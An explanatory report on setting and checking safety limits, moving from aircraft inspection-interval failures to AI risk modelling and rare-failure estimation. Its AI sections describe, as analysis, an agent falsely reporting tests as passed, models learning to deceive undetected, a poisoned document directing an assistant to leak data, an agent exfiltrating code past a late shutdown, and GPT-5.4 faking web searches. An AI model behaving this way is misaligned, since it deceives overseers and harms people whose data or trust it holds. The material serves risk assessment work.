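3. Check that the original explanation of how the part fails still holds. Loads, suppliers, repairs and neighbouring parts may all have changed.
4. Lengthen the interval by a modest step, and never past the oldest age in the sample.
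5. Keep the oldest units on the old interval, so that mechanics see any new damage there before the rest of the fleet reaches the same age.
6. Write down in advance which findings will bring back the old interval.

A small sample can be enough if its parts have flown far enough past the proposed limit. Twenty clean fittings at 12,000 flights would support a 9,000-flight limit about as well as 63 clean fittings at 9,000 flights.

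### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS freighter, a three-engined MD-11F, lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. It climbed about 30 feet, struck a warehouse roof and crashed into an industrial area. The three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a pylon. Two metal lugs at the rear of the pylon, one behind the other, hold a steel spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins them to the wing. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, had a groove on its inner surface and had split in two. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started along the edge of the groove, all the way around the race, and covered about 75 percent of the fracture. Both lugs had also broken, and NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*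 records fatigue cracks in each.

The NTSB was still investigating the crash on its first anniversary, according to LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*. The NTSB (2026) hopes to finish by May 2027. It has not yet determined a probable cause, but the documents and testimony from its May 2026 hearing give a detailed history of the bearing.

The manufacturer had classed the lugs as principal structural elements, but not the bearing they held. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by a former Boeing safety engineer, puts the lugs in a lower class, which conflicts with Boeing's testimony to the NTSB. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness told the hearing that the bearing should also be classed as a principal structural element, because its failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue.

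### Ten earlier failures

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings. The guest post gives the aircraft's age for five of them, and Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes some of the damage.

| Date | Flights | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race broken, one lug bent |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | Race broken |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | Race broken, one lug cracked |
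| October 2008 | 11,172 | Race broken |
| February 2009 | 13,650 | Race broken |

Boeing took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In 2007, its safety review board concluded that the case with the cracked lug was "not a safety issue". Boeing told the FAA that a broken bearing would not make the joint fail and that its analysis showed practically no crack growth in the lug. It also said that one lug would hold if the other broke, but both broke on Flight 2976.

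Boeing also relied on visual inspections. It expected mechanics to do a general inspection and a detailed one every 60 months each, staggered so that somebody would look at the mount every 30 months. At the time of the crash, UPS's programme required both at 72-month intervals, and mechanics had last done them in October 2021. They had lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash.

Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove. In 2008 it recommended the new bearing in a service letter, which manufacturers normally use for routine information. The letter did not mention the cracked lug and described existing inspections as sufficient. A revised letter in 2011 covered four broken races on three aircraft but again did not mention damage to the lugs. It still allowed airlines to fit the old design. UPS reviewed both letters and decided to do nothing further.

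Nobody had the full list of failures before the crash. According to Aviation Week, operators reported seven of the ten to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. That leaves:

- Boeing only: 5
- FAA only: 2
- Both: 2
- Neither: 1

A regulator can use this kind of overlap to estimate how many cases it has not heard about. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The FAA knew of two of Boeing's seven cases, or 29 percent. If it had heard of the same share of all cases, its four would imply a total of about 14. This estimate is very rough because the overlap is only two cases, and it assumes that reporting a case to one organisation did not change the chance of it being reported to the other. Even so, the FAA could have seen from it that its four reports were probably a small part of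 the total.

The FAA needed better descriptions of problems as well as better reporting. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that the actual crack in the lug in September 2007 never entered the reporting process between Boeing and the FAA. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under that process, and 50 to 100 of them lead to airworthiness directives. Staff with that many reports to sort will give less attention to one that the manufacturer has marked as harmless. The FAA's other source is the difficulty reports that airlines and repair stations file. According to AVweb, witnesses told the hearing that these reports are hard to search for trends because people use different names and codes for the same part.

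### The request to inspect later

The MD-11's lugs were due for their first special detailed inspection at 19,900 flights. In 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ), Boeing asked to raise this to 29,260. Both figures are for the first inspection, though news reports often describe them as the interval between inspections. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, which rounds the new figure to 29,200, nobody had yet done this inspection on the crashed aircraft.

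The request covered 104 principal structural elements and was meant to let airlines do more of their heavy maintenance in one visit. Boeing supported it with a fatigue calculation based on data from the aircraft's certification around 1990. The FAA approved the request after about a month without asking for more information, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

At least five bearings had broken by then, all before 14,000 flights. The lug that cracked in 2007 had been through only 6,058 flights, about a fifth of the proposed limit. Under the FAA's guidance on service findings, the first inspection should have come well before 6,000 flights. The original limit was already too high, and Boeing and the FAA should have been discussing how far to lower it.

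Flight 2976 crashed on the aircraft's 21,043rd flight. Under the old limit, mechanics would have had to examine the lugs by 19,900 flights, which was 1,143 flights before the crash, or about two years at the aircraft's average rate of use. Nobody has established whether the lugs were cracked by then. But in the earlier cases the race split long before 19,900 flights, and mechanics would have had a good chance of finding a split race in a close inspection.

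### What the companies and the FAA said

Boeing's witnesses accepted that the company had misjudged the danger. One testified that Boeing should have told the FAA about the broken bearings when it made the request. The witnesses could not explain the earlier decisions because Boeing no longer had complete records, and the analysis of the first case, from 2002, was missing. A Boeing fleet manager said the cases that led to the updated service letter would be reportable today. Boeing now treats the bearing as a principal structural element, according to STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026), though that article draws heavily on a law firm that represents victims' families.

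UPS's defence is that it relied on Boeing. The company's director of quality assurance testified that UPS would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs. In a submission to the NTSB in July 2026, UPS added that Boeing had put an improved inspection for broken bearings into the maintenance manual, but never into the approved schedule that would have required airlines to do it. This is reasonable, although one of the bearings reported to Boeing before 2011 came from a UPS aircraft.

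ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which did the 2021 inspections, said UPS had asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not signs of a broken bearing. It also pointed out that the Boeing letter calling for changes to the existing inspections had described them as sufficient, WTOP reported. One of its mechanics had not heard of the 2011 letter until investigators asked about it, according to Claims Journal (2026).

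FAA witnesses also said they had misunderstood how serious a broken bearing could be. One said, when discussing the extension, that the agency relies on the applicant for data. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, replied that the FAA knew of the service letter and of two cases that Boeing had reported, and should have asked for more. I find the FAA's answer weak. An approver who sees only the applicant's data cannot discover what the applicant has left out, and the FAA could have checked the airline reports it already had.

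### The MD-11's return

On 8 November 2025, the FAA prohibited further MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft by an approved method. Six days later it extended the ban to the similar DC-10. UPS found broken races on three of its 26 MD-11s and has since retired the fleet.

FedEx resumed flights in May 2026 after the FAA approved Boeing's plan. The plan requires each aircraft to have the new bearing, to have it replaced every 4,000 flights, and to be inspected more often. The replacement limit is about two-thirds of the age at which the earliest known case appeared. That margin seems sensible, since the earlier failures involved the grooved design, which should fail sooner than the new one.

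### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

A series of small extensions can also make an interval dangerously long. On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A long screw turning in a bronze nut moved the aircraft's horizontal tail. The nut's threads had worn almost completely away and then stripped, and the pilots lost control.

Mechanics had two ways of preventing this. They greased the screw to slow the wear, and periodically checked how much the nut had worn by measuring how far it could move on the screw. According to the NTSB's 2002 accident report, Alaska Airlines lengthened both intervals, with the FAA's approval or acceptance:

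| Task | Earlier interval | Interval from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Greasing | 500 flight hours (1987) | 8 months, about 2,550 hours |
| Wear check | 5,000 flight hours (1985) | 30 months, about 9,550 hours |

The greasing interval rose to 1,000, then 1,200, then 1,600 hours before the last change. The later intervals for greasing and wear checks had no limit in flight hours, so the airline could fly its aircraft more without doing either task sooner. The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or 7,200 hours, whichever came first, but Alaska had kept only the 30-month limit.

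Each extension also made the other more dangerous. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 1,000 hours if the job is due every 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours if it is due every 2,550. The wear check is the protection against a missed greasing, and the airline had nearly doubled the interval between those checks as well.

At the aircraft's last check, in September 1997, mechanics first measured movement of 0.040 inches, exactly at the limit. They measured again, got 0.033, and kept the nut. The aircraft then flew nearly 9,000 hours without another check. Normal wear was about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, so even normal wear would have taken the movement past the limit before the next check. The actual wear was roughly ten times as fast. At that rate, mechanics checking after 2,000 hours would have measured about 0.053 inches, well over the limit but still far from failure.

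The NTSB blamed insufficient greasing for the wear. It listed both extensions and the FAA's approval of them as contributing causes, along with a design that had no backup if the threads failed. After the crash, the FAA ordered greasing every 650 hours and wear checks every 2,000. The NTSB wanted airlines to supply technical data and analysis for each task before lengthening any interval that could affect a critical part.

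### Shortening an interval after the PW4000 failures

On 20 February 2021, a fan blade broke in an engine of United Airlines Flight 328, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Denver. Pieces of the engine's casing fell on a suburb, but the crew landed safely and nobody was hurt. The engine was a Pratt & Whitney PW4000, whose hollow titanium fan blades can crack from the inside, where a mechanic can't see. Inspectors therefore vibrated each blade and used an infrared camera to look for heat from a crack.

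A similar blade had broken on another United 777 in 2018, and the FAA had responded in 2019 by requiring this inspection every 6,500 flights. The Denver blade broke 2,979 flights after its last inspection. That single failure, less than halfway through the interval, showed that an interval of 6,500 flights was unsafe, however many other blades had lasted longer.

Three days later, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the blades before the next flight. In 2022 it shortened the interval between infrared inspections to 1,000 flights and added ultrasonic tests every 275 flights. The NTSB concluded that inspectors had missed faint signs of the crack, and that inspections were too far apart to catch it later. The shorter interval addressed the second problem, but the added ultrasonic tests mattered too, because inspectors relying on infrared alone could have missed the same faint signs again.

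### Questions to ask before granting an extension

An approver should get written answers to these questions and check them against records that the applicant does not control:

1. What is the youngest age at which anyone has found damage to this part, or to a part that touches it? If it is below the proposed limit, refuse the extension unless engineers have found the cause and removed it from every unit.
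2. How complete is the list of cases? Compare the manufacturer's list with the regulator's own reports and with repair records from several operators. If many cases appear in only one of them, there are probably others that appear in none.
3. How many units have passed the proposed age, and how did inspectors examine them? Don't count inspections that could not have found the damage.
4. Does the supporting calculation use service data, or only what designers assumed before the type entered use?
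5. What does the case for safety assume about other parts and other inspections? Ask whether operators really do those inspections, and how often.
6. How far has the interval moved from the original, counting every earlier extension? Four increases took Alaska's greasing interval from 500 hours to about 2,550.
7. What happens if mechanics miss one inspection or do it badly? If the next would come too late, the interval is too long.
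8. Which other intervals are changing at the same time, and does the safety of this one depend on them?
9. What finding would cancel the extension, who has to report it, and how quickly?

Applicants often say that the new interval fits their maintenance schedule better. That is a fair reason to ask for an extension, but it isn't evidence that the extension is safe.

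## Listing an AI system's catastrophic failure points and setting limits for them

Engineers listing an airliner's failure points have drawings that show what each part does, but no such drawings exist for a frontier AI model. Developers fit billions or trillions of numerical values to data, and nobody designs the model's internal logic, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. An analyst can't take one value at a time and ask what would happen if it failed.

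AI systems also tend to lack a specification. A valve that sticks open has clearly failed, but often nobody has written down what a correct answer from an AI system would be. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that these two gaps make hazard analysis very difficult. It recommends studying the whole system around the AI before the AI itself.

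### What goes on the list instead of parts

Analysts list capabilities, behaviours and safeguards. For an imaginary AI agent that writes software inside a company, the first rows might look like this:

| Item | Failure mode | Effect | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: finding security flaws | An intruder uses it against another company | A break-in | The victim, perhaps |
| Behaviour: reporting on its work | Reports tests as passed that it never ran | Faulty code enters use | Nobody, until the code fails |
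| Safeguard: automatic monitor | Does not flag a harmful command | None, while the agent behaves well | Nobody |
| Safeguard: shutdown command | Takes effect too late | The damage is already done | Everyone, afterwards |

In the first row, the agent works correctly but does a task for the wrong person. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, tell assessors to look separately for harms from competence and harms from incompetence. They expect competence to cause the larger harms, and these are harder to find because testing whether the system works correctly will not reveal them.

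The monitor in the third row is a hidden failure, like the petrol depot's high-level switch. Training can also turn a visible failure into a hidden one, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor now at the AI research institute MIRI. If developers train a model to pass the tests that catch deception, it may learn to deceive without getting caught, and the list would then wrongly show the fault as corrected.

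Some safety engineers would keep the older methods and change the guide words that prompt a team to look for failures. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, the team asks what would happen with "more flow" or "no flow" in each pipe. Chambers (2025), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds the guide words "Misinterpretation", "Overconfidence" and "Drift" for AI.

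### A poisoned document

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method that nuclear analysts use to estimate the chance of core damage. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item in these four categories, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They then trace each harm step by step.

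One of their examples is an office assistant that looks up answers in a store of documents:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to the store.
2. An attacker supplies a document with instructions hidden in it.
3. The assistant processes the document and keeps it.
4. Somebody asks an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. It sends confidential data to an outsider.
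6. The people whose data it was lose their privacy.

This produces a chain that a safeguard could break at several points. The example has no likelihood or severity attached, but the framework has tables for both, and invented numbers show how they work:

- Somebody plants such a document within a year: 1 in 10
- The filter lets it through: 3 in 10
- The assistant obeys it and the data gets out: 1 in 10
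- Chance of a leak: 0.003 a year, or about 1 in 330

That falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the leak cost $300 million, it would be in the second of six severity levels, which starts at $200 million or 20 deaths. In the framework's table, this combination has a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The bands are wide because narrower ones would suggest a precision that nobody has. But the same combination of likelihood and severity bands covers risks from a 1 in 1,000 chance of 20 deaths to a 1 in 100 chance of almost 700. The expected deaths could be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 7, so a regulator with a limit of three expected deaths could not tell whether the system exceeded it.

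The summary report also gives only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. A system with one level-4 scenario gets the same summary result as a system with a hundred, whereas fleet calculations for aircraft add risks up. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, and a reviewer should always ask for it. The likelihood scale jumps from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion, so it has no level for aviation's limit of one in a billion.

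The tool that implements the framework is a spreadsheet. Its website, PRA for AI, describes the tool as an alpha version and lists a detailed case study among the planned updates.

### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius applied STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders. Mylius started from six possible losses and 18 hazards, then asked how each command in the system could be unsafe. The command to shut the agent down could be unsafe in four ways: staff might not give it during a leak, give it when there is no leak, give it too late, or keep the agent off for too long.

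Mylius then asked why staff might give the shutdown command late. In the resulting scenario, they detect the agent trying to send code out but leave it running because its work is urgent and they believe closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff disagree but lack the authority to overrule the research managers, who underestimate how much harm a leak would do. The code gets out even though the monitor worked and the shutdown command would have worked.

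No test of the model could have revealed this fault, because it is in the company. The company can fix it with little effort by deciding in advance who can order a shutdown and letting nobody overrule that person for commercial reasons.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to analyse a typical developer's coding agent and found a similar problem. A shutdown can come too late because approval takes time or because the warning is waiting in a queue. The documents described a 30-minute monitoring delay. If an agent can do serious damage in five minutes, that delay is longer than the detection window, and even a perfect monitor would report the damage only after it was done. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also singles out badly timed commands, because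 an AI system can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that the published rules name someone who can expand an agent's use but no one who can restrict it. A regulator could ask a company about this now, without estimating any probabilities.

They declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity because they thought numbers based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. Analysts have no records of how often such failures occur, and no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

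### Capability thresholds and risk guidelines

Most company safety frameworks set their limits as capability thresholds. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that such phrases identify the right danger but find them too vague to enforce consistently. They also stress that a capability is only a source of risk. The harm depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended.

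A risk guideline, like the FAA's limit of three expected deaths, says how much harm is tolerable whatever its source. Take an imaginary kind of attack that kills 200 people each time it succeeds:

- Without the model: 10 attempts a year × 1 in 1,000 = 0.01 successes
- With the model: 20 attempts a year × 1 in 200 = 0.1 successes
- Added deaths: 0.09 × 200 = 18 a year

A capability threshold can show that this model needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong they must be. If a regulator tolerated three added deaths a year, the safeguards would have to remove five-sixths of the added risk. If the developer offered the model only to a few vetted laboratories, the model's capability would be the same, but the added deaths might be close to zero.

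The advantage of a threshold is that a developer can test for it before release, without knowing how many people will attempt an attack. But a test that fails to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, so the model may have crossed the threshold without the developer noticing.

Researchers are trying to estimate the other numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, published by Malcolm Murray and colleagues in 2025, that starts with the current rate of an attack, taken from historical data. Experts then estimate how an AI model with a given test score would change each step of the attack, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. The method has produced results for cyberattacks, which have such historical data. The baseline rate will get harder to measure as more attackers use AI, because fewer attacks will show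 what people can do without it.

Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked. In the example above, a more capable AI model would probably attract more attackers and make each one more likely to succeed.

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers must show that they meet the limit. AI developers have mostly written both the limits and the responses to them themselves.

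### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

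Jackson and colleagues see the law as part of a shift towards measurable limits, but the law gives a number only for the size of the harm, not its probability. A "material" risk could therefore be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. By comparison, a dam whose failure would kill 50 people exceeds the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline if its chance of failure is above 1 in 50,000 a year.

The EU's Code of Practice relies on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which has no figure for either. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but this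 figure helps decide which developers have extra duties and does not limit how much risk they may create.

Under the Code, developers set their own levels of acceptable risk. They must also model the risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these. Carlucci and colleagues similarly say that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control fully enough for consistent oversight.

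### Whether to set limits in numbers

Touzet and colleagues want regulators to set numerical risk tolerances first. Developers would then model the ways their system could do harm, independent experts would audit that work, and regulators would compare the results with the tolerances before certifying the system for use. Touzet and colleagues also want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, much as the FAA prohibits aircraft designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could be catastrophic. They concede that nobody can give such guarantees for today's opaque AI models, and they leave the choice of tolerances to policymakers.

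Other critics focus on the reasoning behind a claim of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965, and several AI developers have adopted the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests on a finished model. Engineers judge an aircraft engine safe based on decisions made throughout its design as well as on tests. A full safety case for an AI model would start before training, for example with whether to limit what the model learns about weapons, and continue until the developer retires the model.

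The two proposals are compatible because a safety case needs a standard of acceptable risk, and a risk model can supply part of the evidence for the case. A safety case without a preset limit is easier to abuse. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the people writing such a case may define the system's use so narrowly that the argument doesn't cover the worst risks.

The MIRI essay applies the refinery's standards to AI. Its author estimates that a well-run refinery accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death from any single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew on a mission. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The author argues that a mature industry would stop work immediately at such odds and would not restart until its best experts had agreed on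 a far lower figure.

The essay draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the chance was above 3 in a million. A 5 percent risk is more than 16,000 times as high. The author guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5 percent risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which is still at least 16 times Compton's limit.

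The weakness of this argument is that it treats the survey's 5 percent as a failure rate. Refinery engineers have decades of records and detailed models of how their equipment fails. Compton's colleagues could calculate from known physics whether the air would burn. The survey figure is not based on failure data or on an agreed account of how the catastrophe would happen, as the essay largely concedes. It also covers a whole field over many years, while the refinery's limits apply to one hazard in one year.

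This is a good reason not to enter 5 percent into a formula, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Even if the experts overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, it would still be well above Compton's limit. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the burden of proof. According to the essay, mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can show it is safe enough, so missing data would count against the developer. Those who reject the survey odds often treat missing data as a reason to wait for more.

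A regulator does not have to settle this before setting limits. Numerical tolerances are most defensible for kinds of misuse that have already occurred, such as cyberattacks. For loss of control, the FAA's rule on single failures may be more useful, because an inspector can apply it without knowing how likely a failure is. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the monitoring of its actions. Exceptions made over a few months to save time could weaken all three together. Under the FAA's rule, the company could not count them as separate layers of protection until it had shown that they were independent.

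## Estimating how often an AI system fails in rare ways

A numerical limit on risk is little use unless somebody can estimate whether an AI system meets it. The number of people using these systems makes this difficult. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, and people send it a million queries a day:

- Dangerous answers expected in use: 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 a day
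- Dangerous answers expected in a test of 3,000 queries: 3,000 × 0.000001 = 0.003

The test has about a 1 in 330 chance of revealing a fault that users will probably encounter within a day or two. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would only support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which could still mean 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

Larger tests soon become too expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes 10 million queries. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each query.

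### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 999 safe answers and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even if every answer in a test was safe, some queries had higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones indicate how likely a harmful answer would be across a larger number of queries.

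The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter record:

1. Draw a few hundred test queries of the kind expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's chance p of a bad answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
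4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line in step 4.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In an imaginary test, the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. That takes −ln p from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and the rest follows:

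| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to a few test results. If the second figure had been 1 in 2,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 177 instead of 1 in 49.

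Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models they were built from. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then checked the forecasts against the larger sets. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

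The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage, because a regulator would rather have errors on the high side. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller trial sampled whole answers. In that trial, the method predicted whether the worst query would get a bad answer more than half the time, and it was right in 75 percent of cases.

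Developers may be able to make their models' failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes further training that makes forecasts by the same method more accurate. A model's owner can then better judge how much protection it needs, though the model isn't necessarily safer.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, all trained to refuse them. They first took the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

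| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models almost never comply in their usual answers, which are mostly what a tester sees when looking at one answer per request. A service that handles millions of queries will also produce unusual answers, some of which may comply.

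Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old method for studying rare events:

1. Make versions of the model that give harmful answers more often.
2. Choose the version whose harmful answers are most like those the original would give.
3. Sample several hundred answers from it, and have another AI model judge which are harmful.
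4. Weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the altered version's probability.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, harmless ones included.

Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and their average weight is 1 in 2,000. The estimate for the original model is 200 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, sampling 500 answers directly from the original would find no harmful ones about nine times out of ten.

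In the experiments, the method gave results close to those of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. The main danger is that the sample will probably miss kinds of harmful answers that the original model gives occasionally but the altered version almost never gives. The judge can also be wrong. Since the method needs access to the model's internal values, an outside examiner could not use it on a commercial model without the developer's help.

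### Newer estimates for commercial models

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for runaway answers, which waste computing power. They measured answer length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Their method approaches the rare event in stages. They sent Claude 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. They then generated variations on those prompts that also passed 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth. After a third round of this, 33.5 percent of the new set passed the target of 20,000 tokens:

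0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such answer. The figure for GPT-5.4 was about 1 in 76. But the prompts were strings of tokens drawn by a mathematical rule, unlike anything most users would type. Changing the rule changed some of the results for other models by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as rates in actual use.

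OpenAI takes the opposite approach and replays real conversations. Its researchers remove the last answer from recent conversations, have the new model write replacements, and count the bad ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates after release.

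In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although they were usually better where the rate changed by half or more.

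Replaying conversations works for fairly common failures, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure any rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI system that can kill people, because their operators record every mile and must report crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance without a death needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that driverless cars were no worse:

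3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the RAND Corporation's version of this calculation, in which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. RAND estimates that showing a 20 percent improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, but *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the statistics behind that figure as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

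Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these totals:

| Worst result of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
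| An airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not establish its rate of deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would be only just convincing as evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. With one death, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

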